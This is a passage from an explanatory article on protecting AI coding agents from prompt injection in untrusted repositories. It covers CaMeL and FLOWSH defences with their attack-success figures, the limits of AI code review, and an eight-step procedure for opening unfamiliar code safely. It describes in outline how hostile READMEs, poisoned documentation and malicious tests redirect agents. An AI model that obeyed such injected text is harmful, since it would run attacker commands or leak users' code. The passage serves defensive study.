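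1. A model that sees the user's request, but not the untrusted content, writes a plan of tool calls.
2. A second model reads the untrusted content. It can return a value, such as a name or date, but cannot call tools.
3. A program carries out the plan and checks rules about where each value may go.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the main property control-flow integrity, which means that only the user's instruction and other trusted information can determine the plan. With this property, a hostile README could give the agent a wrong value but couldn't add a command. The rules in step 3 are needed because a wrong value can still do harm, for example if it is the address the agent sends a file to.

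*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) tested CaMeL with and without those rules. Without them, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded with the model MiMo-v2.5. CaMeL blocked every attack when the rules were on, but the agent became far less useful. A newer system, RANDORI, came close to perfect security in the same tests without losing usefulness.

Better engineering may not protect a coding agent when the user tells it to follow instructions in a file. In two of the CaMeL runs without rules, the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, and the attack succeeded because the file was supposed to direct the agent. Developers make similar requests when they ask an agent to set up a project as its README describes. *The LLMbda Calculus* found that four independent systems had trouble with such cases or with disputed test results, and suggests that this is a limit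 of the whole approach.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* found that control-flow integrity can fail when several protected agents work together. If a coding agent delegates searches to helpers, protecting each helper may therefore not protect the group.

FLOWSH, which Microsoft researchers developed, applies a related idea to shell commands. It doesn't require a fixed plan. It labels data by whether its source is trusted and who may read it, and carries the labels along as the agent uses the data. When data is combined, only people allowed to read every part may read the result:

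{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

Similarly, one untrusted input makes the result untrusted. If the agent reads the library's README and then tries to change a protected file, FLOWSH holds the change until the user has seen it, because the decision may depend on untrusted text. If a command has read confidential code and then tries to contact a server that is not allowed to receive it, FLOWSH blocks the request before any data leaves, because nobody can take the data back once it is sent.

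The first two rows of the table compare FLOWSH with a permissive sandbox that asked for approval whenever it couldn't guarantee that an action was safe.

| Test | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| FLOWSH, 17 knowledge-work tasks | 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task | 7.9 points fewer tasks completed |
| FLOWSH, Terminal-Bench command-line tasks | 22.5 times fewer approvals per completed task | 9.7 points fewer tasks completed |
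| FLOWSH, 19 attacks, no approvals possible | No attack succeeded | Highest completion among the defences with no successful attacks |
| CaMeL with its data rules | No attack succeeded | Large loss of usefulness |

The zero for FLOWSH is more convincing than 19 trials would normally be, because Kim and colleagues let the attacker control everything the model wrote after the injection, so the result didn't depend on the model behaving well. The defence still needs correct labels. If a development team marks its whole repository as trusted, the copied library inherits that label and its hostile test can run without being flagged. The missing record of where code came from is therefore a problem for these designs as well as for search.

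### Reviewing what the agent produced

Review is the last chance to catch a flaw that the assistant copied from retrieved code, but it comes too late to block a command that has already run.

Jha and colleagues caution that static analysis, which checks code without running it, detects only known patterns. In their example, an agent reads poisoned documentation and then builds a faulty login check throughout a project without triggering a warning. AI reviewers can look for a wider range of mistakes. Cursor introduced one in September 2026 (Lalkaka, *Bots for the last mile*) and recommends automated security review before code reaches production. But in Sun and colleagues' test, agents reviewing their own vulnerable code missed the flaw about three times in ten. A reviewing agent also reads the repository's text, so the content that misled the coding agent may mislead it too.

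Docker recommends reviewing an agent's changes as though an untrusted contributor had submitted them, including changes to Git hooks, build files, automated workflow settings and editor tasks. Reviewers may overlook these files because they aren't part of the program's main code, and some are hidden from ordinary folder listings.

### How to open an unfamiliar repository

Suppose the team wants to evaluate a new version of the card library before adding it to the payment service. The steps below assume the library may contain hostile instructions and hostile scripts.

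1. **Update the editor and agent first.** Vendors have fixed many of the flaws that let a project run commands on opening, but the fixes protect only people who install them.

2. **Create a disposable environment.** Use a container or virtual machine without the team's passwords, login keys or private code. Don't connect it to a folder on the developer's own machine. If a script runs before the trust question appears, it then finds little to steal. The agent will still need a login for its model, so give it a separate key with a spending limit.

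3. **Clone a specific commit from the original project.** A normal clone leaves out the private Git settings that caused the GitSpawn flaws. If the project arrived as a zip file or on a shared drive, inspect those settings before starting any agent, as Manifold advises in Expert Insights' *Hackers can get Claude Code, Cursor and other AI agents to hack*. Recording the commit also prevents the project from changing between the review and later use.

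4. **Look through the files in a plain text editor.** Read the rules files, agent settings, editor tasks and installation scripts, since an agent may load or run these without being asked. This can reveal crude attacks, but finding nothing doesn't make the project safe.

5. **Ask questions in a read-only mode.** Cursor enforces a read-only sandbox in its Ask mode, and Snowflake has a read-only Plan Mode. The agent can explain what the project does and which commands its tests run, while a planted instruction can't make it change files. The text can still distort the explanation, so check important points in the code.

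6. **Install the packages, then disconnect and run the tests.** Keep commands offline unless a test needs a particular server, and allow only that one. Running tests was the riskiest task in Zhu and colleagues' benchmark, and disconnecting stops a hostile test from sending files out. Installation can run hostile code too, which is why the environment should contain nothing valuable even at this stage.

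7. **Copy out only the changes the team wants.** Review them as an outside contribution and check the name of every new package. This is the point at which to catch a missing security check, an imitation package or an altered build file.

8. **Delete the environment and cancel its key.** A script may have left a background program behind, and deleting the whole environment is more reliable than searching for it. When the library publishes an update, start again from the new commit, because the earlier review covered only the old one.

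For a small library, a developer may reasonably skip the agent and read the code by hand. For a routine update to a well-known package, few teams will go through all eight steps. If they do only one, the disposable environment is the best choice, because it limits the damage from both hostile text and hostile scripts, even when they go undetected.
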